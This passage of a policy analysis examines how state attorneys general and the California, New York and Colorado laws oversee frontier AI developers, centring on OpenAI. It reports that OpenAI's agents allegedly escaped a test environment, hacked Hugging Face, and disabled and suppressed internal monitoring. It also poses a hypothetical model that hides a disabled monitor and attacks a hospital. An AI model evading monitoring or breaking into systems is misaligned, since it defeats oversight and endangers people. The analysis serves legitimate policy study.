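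Moving its headquarters probably would not have freed OpenAI from either state's authority. California's charity law covers any nonprofit that does business or holds assets in the state, so OpenAI would have had to move nearly everything, including researchers who might have joined a rival instead. Bonta could also have gone to court while the charity's assets were still in California. Delaware's authority depends on where OpenAI is incorporated, so a move from San Francisco to Texas would not have affected it.

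OpenAI had a better legal argument that didn't require moving. Under the internal affairs doctrine, the law of the state where a company is incorporated usually governs relations among its directors and owners, which would favour Delaware over California. In a May 2025 letter to Bonta, OpenAI (2025) mentioned the doctrine's "purported inapplicability" without arguing the point, so its lawyers seem to have been saving the objection for later.

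The threat may have worked better as a bargaining tactic. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Asianet Newsable, Altman personally assured Bonta that OpenAI would stay and expand, which helped to clear the deal. Bonta listed the commitment to stay among the concessions he had won. Six of the nine introductory clauses in California's agreement concern OpenAI's ties to the state or benefits to it, such as jobs and tax revenue. None of this helps "all of humanity", the charity's beneficiaries. The study of bank examiners found that state regulators went easier on banks partly out of concern for the local economy, and the same concern may have affected this negotiation.

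There is no direct evidence that Bonta gave up a safety term in return for OpenAI's promise to stay in California. The promise is also weak, because it is subject to the directors' other duties and OpenAI can leave after giving 21 days' notice. The threat to leave may have softened the terms of the deal, but California still sued the company a year later.

### Two offices with the same weaknesses

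No federal agency was already doing this job, so the states' power is not a backstop. The two states did provide some backup for each other, because if either Bonta or Jennings had accepted the December 2024 plan, the other could still have sued. Delaware also hired its own lawyers and a financial adviser, the investment bank Moelis, to check whether the nonprofit was getting a fair deal.

But the two offices were far from independent. They coordinated their reviews, obtained nearly identical terms and relied heavily on what OpenAI told them, so false or missing information could have misled both. California's agreement reduces this risk a little, because Bonta's promise not to object depends on what OpenAI told him being accurate.

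Private parties could not easily correct a mistake either. California's AG can authorise someone else to sue in the state's name, as a "relator". Musk and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, applied for this status, and Bonta refused (OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025)). Musk pursued his own case, and his lawyer said after the settlement that the AGs "cannot sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct" (Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025)). Musk runs a competing AI company, which is a good reason for an AG not to let him sue for the state. But the refusal left the public's claim with the two AGs, and most Americans cannot vote for either of them.

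The arrangement has one advantage over every other case so far. The AGs did not have to wait for a disaster or find a victim before changing how OpenAI makes safety decisions, and the changes apply to the whole company.

### Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI

No charity controls the other leading developers, so AGs don't have the same power over them. The closest case is Anthropic, a Delaware PBC that has some of its directors elected by a trust with no financial stake in the company. But Not For Private Gain points out that AGs primarily regulate nonprofits, not PBCs. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue a PBC's directors for neglecting its public purpose. Anthropic also designed its trust so that the company and some of its shareholders, rather than an AG, could enforce it.

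Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, are ordinary business corporations. Delaware's AG can ask a court to revoke a Delaware company's charter if the company abuses its powers, but a judge is unlikely to dissolve a company that large over a disputed safety decision. Musk's xAI began as a public benefit corporation in Nevada and dropped that status in 2024, which shows how easily a company can give up a public purpose when no charity controls it.

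OpenAI is subject to closer state supervision than its rivals because its founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015. New developers can avoid that supervision by never creating a nonprofit, and OpenAI's experience gives their founders a reason not to create one. Bonta said in September 2026 that his office was looking "very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng 2026, *Rob Bonta*). Against Anthropic, he would have to use laws that apply to any company, such as the unfair competition law or California's new AI safety statute.

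## Frontier AI safety laws in California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers any company that trains the most powerful AI models, whether or not a charity controls the company. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Most of the attorneys general's cases so far have relied on consumer protection laws. The California and New York laws instead address AI that could kill dozens of people or cause a billion dollars in damage. They require companies to disclose how they manage that danger, but don't limit how dangerous a model may be.

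### What developers must publish and report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful calculations a second, would pass that threshold in about a month. Most of the bill's duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

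A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk and what it does if so. The framework must also cover models that only the company's own staff use. With each new model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and of outside evaluators' role.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

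Developers must report four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

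New York copied most of California's law. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that the two states now require identical frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk the same way.

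The New York column below also draws on *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the law firm Davis Polk and, for the penalties, AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who is covered | Frontier developers, with most duties only for large ones | Much the same |
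| What they publish | Safety framework; report on each new model | The same |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Who may sue | Only the attorney general | The attorney general; the new office also enforces some provisions |
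| Maximum penalty | $1 million a violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones; $1,000 a day for not filing required disclosures |

The penalties in California's SB 53 apply only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the law sets no fine for failing to do so.

New York's law may prove stronger because its new office can write rules. If companies publish vague frameworks, the office might be able to require more detail. California's AG cannot write rules under SB 53. An earlier version of the bill would have allowed it, but according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the final version only has the Department of Technology recommend changes to the Legislature. New York will also charge large developers fees to fund its office, according to the encyclopedia article *Responsible AI Safety and Education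 Act*.

The amendments to New York's bill, however, removed a provision that would have let the AG read each company's unredacted safety plan, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. Safety and security reports now go to the Department of Financial Services instead.

### One incident, from the laboratory to a penalty

Suppose that in March 2027 a large developer is using an unreleased model for internal coding work. The model switches off a monitoring program and hides the change. It then breaks into a hospital's network and disrupts equipment, injuring a patient.

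| Stage | What California can learn | What it must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Before the incident | The published framework; summaries of risk assessments | That the company ran sound tests and described them fairly |
| Discovery | Nothing, unless the company or a victim notices | That the company's monitoring works |
| Report | The date, a short description and whether the model was in internal use | That the company judged the incident correctly and left out nothing important |
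| Inquiry | Records and testimony that the AG demands | That the company hands over everything relevant |
| Penalty | Whether the company broke a reporting duty or its own framework | That the framework was strict enough to matter |

California's reporting period starts on the day the developer discovers the incident. If the developer discovers it on 10 March, its report is due in New York by 13 March and in California by 25 March. If it never connects the hospital's problem with its model, the period never starts. A company with poor monitoring therefore has longer to report than one with good monitoring. This is a realistic worry, because OpenAI learned of its agents' attack on Hugging Face only when Hugging Face told it.

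The patient's injury makes this incident reportable. If nobody had been hurt, the developer would have had to decide for itself whether the model's deception showed a "materially increased catastrophic risk". A company that doesn't want to file a report has an incentive to decide that there was no such risk.

The incident report can be brief. California's SB 53 requires the developer to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and to say whether the model was in internal use. The developer does not have to attach the model's activity logs. The Office of Emergency Services, which mostly deals with disasters such as wildfires, must review the report, but the law gives it no power to inspect the laboratory or test the model.

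The AG has stronger tools and could demand the logs with an investigative subpoena. But SB 53 doesn't require the emergency office to pass reports to the AG, although the office may send them to other state agencies. A subpoena can also take months to produce anything useful, and California says it got little from OpenAI over Hugging Face.

An employee could give the AG a better account. SB 53 bars developers from punishing staff who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, but it protects only those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. An engineer who came across the disabled monitor while doing other work would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

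The penalty depends on whether the company met its duties, not on how badly the patient was hurt. If it followed its framework and reported on time, it would owe nothing under SB 53, though the patient could still sue for negligence. If it reported late, misled the public about its monitoring and broke its framework once, California could seek up to $3 million. New York could seek up to $7 million for the same three violations if a court treated the second and third as subsequent violations, with up to $1 million for the first and $3 million for each of the others.

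Outsiders would probably not learn about an incident from the state, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law. Starting in 2027, the state's emergency office must produce an annual summary, but it will not name companies. The exemption also means outsiders cannot tell whether any developer has reported an incident during the law's first year.

### Should the states trust developers this much?

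Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) argues that managing catastrophic risk requires verified compliance, while SB 53 provides only "disclosure of intentions". This is mostly right, because a developer chooses its own thresholds and safeguards and can change them if it publishes the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. It could loosen an inconvenient rule shortly before releasing a model.

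*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report on how to implement SB 53, defends the law's general approach. It argues that AI changes so quickly that early rules could entrench bad policies, while waiting for better evidence could leave the public exposed. Letting companies design their own practices produces evidence for later laws, provided that government bodies can check it. The report acknowledges that California still has to strengthen outside evaluation and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

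The argument is convincing for safety tests, because nobody yet knows which tests a legislature should require. It is less convincing for incident reports, because a state doesn't need to understand how to control advanced models before it asks for the logs of one that has escaped.

Making voluntary promises binding is still useful. If a developer breaks its framework, the AG can sue without finding a victim or a deceived customer. Having to find one was the main difficulty in using consumer protection law against dangerous agents. The law also covers dangers from unreleased models.

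### The attack that SB 53 did not cover

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was the first prominent test of SB 53, and the state said the attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold. Brandon Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, thought Newsom should have signed an earlier, stricter bill.

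The state's reading is plausible. The California Department of Justice alleges that hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, but nobody seems to have died or been injured, and there is no sign of damage near $1 billion. Only the fourth kind of incident, deception of the developer, could easily have applied. It requires proof that the model deceived OpenAI and that this materially increased catastrophic risk. The agents' escape from their test environment does not prove either point.

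Later events look closer to the fourth kind. The state alleges that OpenAI's experimental agents also attacked the company's own infrastructure and obtained administrator-level access to critical systems. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring. If those agents deceived OpenAI outside a test designed to provoke it, the company probably had to tell the state within 15 days. The confidentiality rule prevents outsiders from checking whether it did.

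SB 1047, a stricter bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required a report within 72 hours if a model acted autonomously, without a user's request, in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. The Hugging Face attack would have been more likely to meet that test, because the test did not require an injury or deception. The bill would also have mandated audits and banned some releases.

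In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by expanding its safeguards (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company had previously opposed the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Its new position came a month after its own models carried out a hack, so it was partly an effort to limit the damage to its reputation. The change still helps Wiener, because lowering the reporting threshold would require a new act of the Legislature, and OpenAI will find it harder to oppose one.

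### Complaints against OpenAI, and no penalty so far

California does not appear to have sought or collected a penalty under SB 53 by early December 2026, although the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, has publicly accused OpenAI of breaking the law several times. New York's law is not yet in force.

The first accusation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. OpenAI rated the model's cybersecurity risk as "high", and at that level the company's safety framework required extra safeguards against a model acting deceptively or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI released the model without them. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI said the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed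 this one could not do. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive test for that ability and that the framework's wording was "ambiguous".

A court might well have accepted that reply, since SB 53 exempts false statements that a company makes reasonably and in good faith. The exemption doesn't cover a failure to follow the framework, though. The dispute also gives companies a reason to write vague promises, because the AG can prove a breach more easily when a framework is clear.

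The second accusation, in September, is easier to check. OpenAI published a new framework in May, in which it promised to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories:

- cyber offence
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- harmful manipulation
- loss of control

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no such tiers in OpenAI's reports on the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and had rated Astra's cyber risk "critical", the highest level.

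That reply is only partly convincing. The older assessments show that OpenAI did not ignore the most serious cyber risks. But according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework does not assess loss of control, so it can't fill the gap in the category that matters most after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI might have assigned the tiers privately, but SB 53 requires a large developer to publish summaries of the assessments it makes under its framework, along with their results.

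The California Attorney General's office told Nolan in February that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. In its later announcement about Hugging Face, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), the office said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law. An investigation under SB 53 may therefore exist without the public knowing.

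When California sued OpenAI in November, the caption of its complaint cited the unfair competition and public nuisance laws instead of SB 53. Boone reports that Bonta wants a judge to order changes in OpenAI's practices and make the company give up profits from the alleged misconduct. SB 53 provides only a penalty. OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified, and that the company had since strengthened its safeguards and published independent reports on the attack.

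California's unfair competition law can also lead to larger penalties. At $2,500 each, 400 violations add up to one maximum penalty under SB 53, and a misleading safety claim could reach far more than 400 customers. SB 53 may still help in such a case, because the unfair competition law treats a breach of another law as an unfair practice, and SB 53 does not limit remedies under existing law. A developer's breach of its framework could therefore support an injunction, although no court seems to have ruled on this.

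### How much is $1 million to a leading developer?

A single maximum penalty of $1 million is tiny for the largest companies. Meta, which develops advanced AI models, took in that much advertising revenue about every 2.2 minutes in the second quarter of 2026. For a developer with annual revenue just above the $500 million threshold, the penalty would be about 0.2% of that revenue.

Penalties for several violations could add up, but SB 53 doesn't explain how to count violations. If a court counted one violation for each of the three OpenAI models without risk tiers, the maximum penalty would be $3 million. If it counted the missing tiers in each of the four risk categories separately, there would be 12 violations and the maximum would be $12 million. Amendments to New York's bill cut its maximum penalties by 90%, from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

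A company would not delay an important model to avoid a fine of this size. A formal finding that it broke its safety promises could matter more, especially if the company is about to go public or sells to cautious customers such as banks. But that depends on the AG being willing to bring a case, and so far no company has had to defend its framework in court.

### Did the laws play a part in OpenAI's September pause?

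OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. The company described the pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). No public evidence connects the pause to either state's law.

SB 53 does not let any official order a pause, and New York's law was not in force. Limited internet access would not by itself be a reportable incident, because it can happen without injury or deception. California served its subpoena on OpenAI more than a week after the pause began, so the subpoena cannot have prompted it.

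SB 53 could have had an indirect effect by making a company's framework binding, which would have turned a promise to stop training after a loss of control into a legal duty. OpenAI does not appear to have given that as its reason, and the scrutiny that followed the Hugging Face attack is a simpler explanation. SB 53 also let OpenAI decide when to resume.

### The letter from 26 attorneys general

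During the pause, on 24 September 2026, 26 AGs asked Congress to regulate AI development. ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI* (2026) counts 23 states, the District of Columbia and American Samoa, but it names 24 states, including New York. Almost all the signatories are Democrats, though Oklahoma's Republican AG also signed.

The attorneys general asked for federal oversight of safety testing and for international cooperation to pace AI's progress. They also wanted those in charge of AI development to be able to make safety decisions "unburdened by profit maximization". They said that a federal law must not preempt state AI regulation and must give them full authority to enforce its rules (Minnesota Attorney General's office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans*, 2026).

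In their letter, the AGs wrote that they were working to hold developers accountable under existing state laws, but that "federal oversight is urgently needed to prevent future disasters". They distinguished punishing a company after an incident from preventing one, and asked for federal help with prevention. California and New York both signed, as did Illinois, which has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The states with the most direct powers over severe AI risks therefore did not think those powers were enough, and no state can negotiate a slowdown with China.

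The AGs did not concede that states should leave AI regulation to Congress, or that their existing laws don't cover AI developers. California sued OpenAI less than two months later. The signatories also do not speak for all states. Arizona is the only signatory among the nine states that have sued OpenAI over ChatGPT.

The attorneys general's request for enforcement power is partly self-interested, since it would give their offices more authority. But it is also well justified, because a federal AI safety rule with only one enforcer could lose its force after a change of leadership, as the Rytr order did. Congress has already let AGs enforce federal rules on children's privacy and consumer finance.

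The prospects for such a law are uncertain. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI, and some bills in Congress would suspend laws like SB 53. It also identifies a possible basis for agreement, because Michigan and Massachusetts have considered bills that, like the California and New York laws, centre on published safety frameworks.

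SB 53 already offers one way to combine federal rules with state enforcement. The Office of Emergency Services may let developers follow a federal incident-reporting standard instead of California's if the federal standard is at least roughly as strict. A developer that chooses this option and breaks the federal standard also breaks SB 53. California's AG could then seek a penalty even if Congress had given AGs no power to enforce the federal standard, as long as Congress had left SB 53 in force.

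## The federal challenge to Colorado's AI law

In May 2024 Colorado passed the first broad state law against discrimination by AI systems. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the suit on xAI's side on 24 April. By trying to stop a state from enforcing its own law, the federal government went further than it had in fair lending, where federal agencies had stopped bringing a type of case and left it to the states.

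Colorado's legislature repealed the law in May 2026, before it took effect and before any judge ruled on it. The state's governor and attorney general had wanted to change the law for almost two years, so the repeal may be less of a federal victory than it looks.

### What the 2024 law required

The law covered "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that made, or were a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about a Colorado resident. These decisions concerned jobs, education, lending, housing, insurance, health care, legal services and essential government services. The law defined algorithmic discrimination as any unlawful difference in treatment or impact that disfavoured people because of a characteristic such as race, sex, age or disability. This definition included disparate impact, the doctrine that federal agencies have abandoned.

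Suppose a Denver lender licensed a model to score loan applicants. Colorado's AI law would have required the model's developer to take reasonable care to protect applicants from foreseeable discrimination, tell the lender how it had tested for bias, and publish a summary of how it managed the risk. If the developer found that the model had probably discriminated, it would have had 90 days to tell the attorney general. The lender, as the "deployer", would have needed a risk management programme and a yearly impact assessment. Only the attorney general could have enforced these duties, with penalties of up to $20,000 a violation.

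The reports to the attorney general could have been the most useful part of Colorado's law. In the Earnest case, rejected applicants had little chance of discovering that their college had counted against them. The law would have made companies look for such problems and disclose them before anyone complained.

Governor Jared Polis signed the bill, but said he worried about a patchwork of state laws and objected that the bill regulated the results of AI systems regardless of intent. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) quotes Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, as saying in August 2025 that the law was "really problematic" and "needs to be fixed". Legislators could not agree on how to fix it, so that month they only delayed its start from 1 February to 30 June 2026. In March 2026 a working group that Polis had convened proposed dropping the duty to prevent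 discrimination.

### How the state came to pause enforcement

The Justice Department had never before intervened in a case against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*. Weiser joined xAI and the department in asking the court to suspend the case's deadlines because the legislature might soon change the law. A magistrate judge agreed on 27 April, 18 days after xAI sued.

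Accounts differ on whether the pause covered only xAI or the whole law. *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026) describes a promise not to enforce the law against xAI, while Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) describes a pause for the whole law. Under the order, the state could not penalise violations that occurred up to 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction. The difference soon stopped mattering because Polis signed a replacement law on 14 May.

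The federal intervention probably added some urgency, but the replacement law resembled the working group's March proposal, which came before both complaints. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* describes the bill's support as broad and bipartisan. Colorado is therefore a weak test of whether the Justice Department can defeat a state determined to defend its law.

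### Does requiring fair decisions restrict speech?

The pause seems to have come before Colorado had to set out a full defence, so the state's likely arguments have to be inferred from earlier cases. xAI mainly claimed that the law violated the First Amendment. It argued that its choices about how to train its chatbot, Grok, are a form of expression, and that having to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" would force it to build Colorado's views about fairness into Grok's answers.

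This is weak as an objection to the duty of care. A bank that rejects a borrower is making a decision, and the state can regulate that decision even if a computer wrote the explanation. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court observed that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring can require an employer to take down a "White Applicants Only" sign. Colorado's duty also covered only a system's "intended and contracted uses". xAI already barred ordinary Grok users from making high-stakes automated decisions about people, but it had no express ban for business customers. It could have added one, or sold businesses a separately tested version, without changing how Grok discusses race with everyone else.

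xAI's objection to the disclosure rules was stronger. Courts are suspicious of laws that make companies describe their own conduct in politically contested terms. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they handled content such as hate speech. "Algorithmic discrimination" is a contested term too, since Colorado's definition exempted some efforts to increase diversity. But xAI has also lost on disclosure. Cooper and colleagues note that a judge refused to block a California law requiring AI developers to describe their training data, and that xAI appealed.

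A broad ruling for xAI on disclosure could have affected laws in other states. The frontier safety laws in California and New York also require companies to describe risks they might prefer not to discuss, although those risks are a less divisive subject than race.

### The equal protection claims

The Justice Department argued only that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. It used a provision of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that lets it join private equal protection suits, which probably explains why it did not adopt xAI's other claims.

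According to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026), the department argued that liability for statistical disparities would compel companies to discriminate. It also argued that the law authorised discrimination, because it exempted AI used to expand a pool of applicants or customers "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

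The argument about compulsion depends on how a company would remove a disparity. Suppose an employer uses a model to fill 100 jobs from two equally large groups of applicants, and the model picks 70 from one group and 30 from the other. If the employer reserved 50 jobs for each group, 20 of the 70 would be rejected because of their group, and the department's objection would be reasonable. But suppose the gap arose because the model favoured people who lived near the office, even though distance did not predict performance. The employer could remove that variable and hire whoever then ranked highest, without considering anyone's race.

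Colorado required reasonable care, which would often have meant the second kind of correction. The U.S. Supreme Court drew a similar line in *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015). It allowed disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, but preferred race-neutral remedies and warned that liability based on statistics alone would raise serious constitutional questions. The department's first claim therefore looks too broad under current precedent, though the court is more sceptical of disparate impact now than it was in 2015.

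The claim about the exemption was stronger. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the use of race in admissions to remedy discrimination in society generally. Colorado could have replied that advertising a job more widely is different from choosing employees by race, and that other civil rights laws would still have prohibited choosing by race. Even if the department had won, a judge might have struck out only the exemption.

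### Can Colorado regulate a company in California?

The Constitution also limits how far states may burden interstate commerce, under a doctrine called the dormant Commerce Clause. xAI is a Nevada company based in California, with no office in Colorado. It complained that the law could apply to a decision made entirely elsewhere if it affected one Colorado resident. For example, the law might have covered AI software used by a doctor in another state who saw a patient from Colorado.

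Colorado had a good answer for most cases. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small enclosures, although farmers outside California raised nearly all the pigs. States may generally set conditions for products sold to their residents, even if sellers then change what they do in other states, and xAI sells Grok in Colorado. Its complaint about the travelling patient was fairer, but a judge could have fixed that problem by limiting the law to decisions connected with the state.

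xAI also called terms such as "high-risk" too vague, a problem that the attorney general could have reduced by writing rules. Neither xAI nor the department claimed that an existing federal law displaced Colorado's. There was no federal AI statute for them to rely on.

### What Colorado will enforce from January 2027

No version of the law was in force in early December 2026. Morrison Foerster (2026) confirms that the 2024 act will never take effect, and its replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The 2024 column below draws on xAI's complaint. The other column draws on Davis Polk, Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026), and 葉's Taiwanese news report *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (2026).

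| | 2024 law | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Reasonable care by developers and deployers | No such duty; older civil rights laws still apply |
| Internal checks | Risk programmes and yearly impact assessments | Records only |
| People who get a bad decision | Explanation and a chance to appeal | Explanation within 30 days, correction of wrong data, and human review |
| Private lawsuits under the act | None | None |
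| Time to fix a violation | No general grace period | 60 days, until 2030, unless the violation is knowing or repeated |

The replacement will help a person whose file contains a mistake. If a model rejects a tenant because of somebody else's eviction, the tenant can find out and correct the record. The replacement will do much less about disparate impact, because an explanation of one decision cannot show that a model rejects one group far more often than another. To find that pattern, the attorney general would have to investigate without the company reports that the 2024 law required.

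The grace period also weakens deterrence. If a lender failed to send explanations to 500 rejected applicants and a court counted each failure as a violation, the maximum penalty would be $10 million, or $20,000 per violation. But a lender that corrected a first, unintentional mistake within 60 days would usually owe nothing.

Weiser's office has promised to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) replied for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, that such a promise does not bind anyone and asked for at least 12 months to comply. Crenshaw is right that the promise gives companies little certainty, because Weiser's term ends in January 2027 and a successor will make almost every enforcement decision.

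xAI's case could still affect the new law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that the case might delay its start. But the duty and the exemption that the Justice Department attacked are both gone, and no court appears to have blocked the replacement by early December.

Colorado also regulated other kinds of AI despite federal opposition. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* describes a second law, passed in May 2026, that also takes effect on 1 January. It will require chatbot companies to estimate users' ages, prepare for conversations about suicide and report to the attorney general every year.

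### The president's order and its limits

The Colorado intervention followed from President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025, which criticised the state's law and directed the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force. The department's memo of 9 January, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), says the group's "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the president's policy. The task force may argue that these laws burden interstate commerce, conflict with federal regulations or are otherwise unlawful.

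The Commerce Department was supposed to publish a list of "onerous" state laws by 11 March 2026. It had not done so by 29 April, when Cooper and colleagues wrote about the Colorado case. The order also told the department to deny states with such laws some of the funding from a $42.5 billion broadband programme, as far as federal law allowed. It told other agencies to consider giving some grants only to states that promised not to enforce their AI laws while they received the money.

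For an attorney general, that condition could work like a temporary repeal, because the statute would remain law but the state would have agreed not to enforce it. Congress controls federal spending, so whether agencies can impose such terms depends on what it wrote into each grant programme. Courts also require grant conditions to be clear in advance and related to the purpose of the money, and a condition about hiring algorithms has little to do with laying broadband cable. Weiser said he would go to court if the administration withheld funds because of Colorado's law.

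The president cannot cancel a state law at will. The Constitution gives itself, federal laws made under it, and treaties priority over state law. An executive order can override a state law only if it rests on power that the Constitution or Congress has given the president. President George W. Bush instructed state courts to comply with a ruling of the International Court of Justice, but in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) the U.S. Supreme Court held that his memorandum could not displace Texas's rules on criminal appeals.

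The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, goes further and argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that EPIC has contested every federal preemption move since the order. EPIC is right about the president, but its claim about agencies is too strong as a general rule, since the OCC exempted national banks from state lending laws in 2004. The OCC was using powers Congress had given it over banks, and no agency has comparable power over AI companies.

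Federal agencies can still pressure states. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) describes a July proposal that named Colorado's law two months after the state repealed it. The proposal was probably the FTC's draft policy statement on chatbots' answers, since the December order had told the FTC to explain when state laws that alter "truthful outputs" conflict with the FTC Act. A company could cite such a statement in court, but a judge would not have to agree with it.

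The Justice Department has also opposed a state law that has little to do with diversity. Minnesota banned "nudification" technology, which turns ordinary photographs into fake nude images, and xAI sued in July 2026 (Levy and Ortutay, 2026, *Elon Musk's xAI sues Minnesota*). The department supported xAI in August, while a judge was considering whether to block the ban (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). The December order exempted child safety laws from the preemption bill that the White House was to draft, but not from lawsuits. State laws on sexual images are therefore less safe from federal challenge than that exemption suggests.

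### What Congress has tried

Congress can override state AI laws, which the president cannot do, but it has failed to agree on how. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed that provision on 1 July by 99 votes to one. Republicans tried again that autumn (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but Congress left the proposal out of its annual defence bill. The president issued his order days later.

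The next serious attempt was a narrower draft, released on 4 June 2026 by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would suspend state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), it would also require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. That headline overstates the draft's effect on consumer protection. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes the suspension as covering laws related to AI development.

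| Federal measure | Status in early December 2026 | What attorneys general would keep |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits by the Task Force | Authorised since January 2026 | Every state law that a judge has not blocked |
| Conditions on grants | Ordered in December 2025 | Everything except AI laws that a state agrees not to enforce |
| Ten-year moratorium | Senate rejected it in July 2025 | General laws that treat AI like comparable products |
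| Three-year suspension | Draft; neither chamber appears to have passed it | General consumer and civil rights laws, and probably laws on how businesses use AI |

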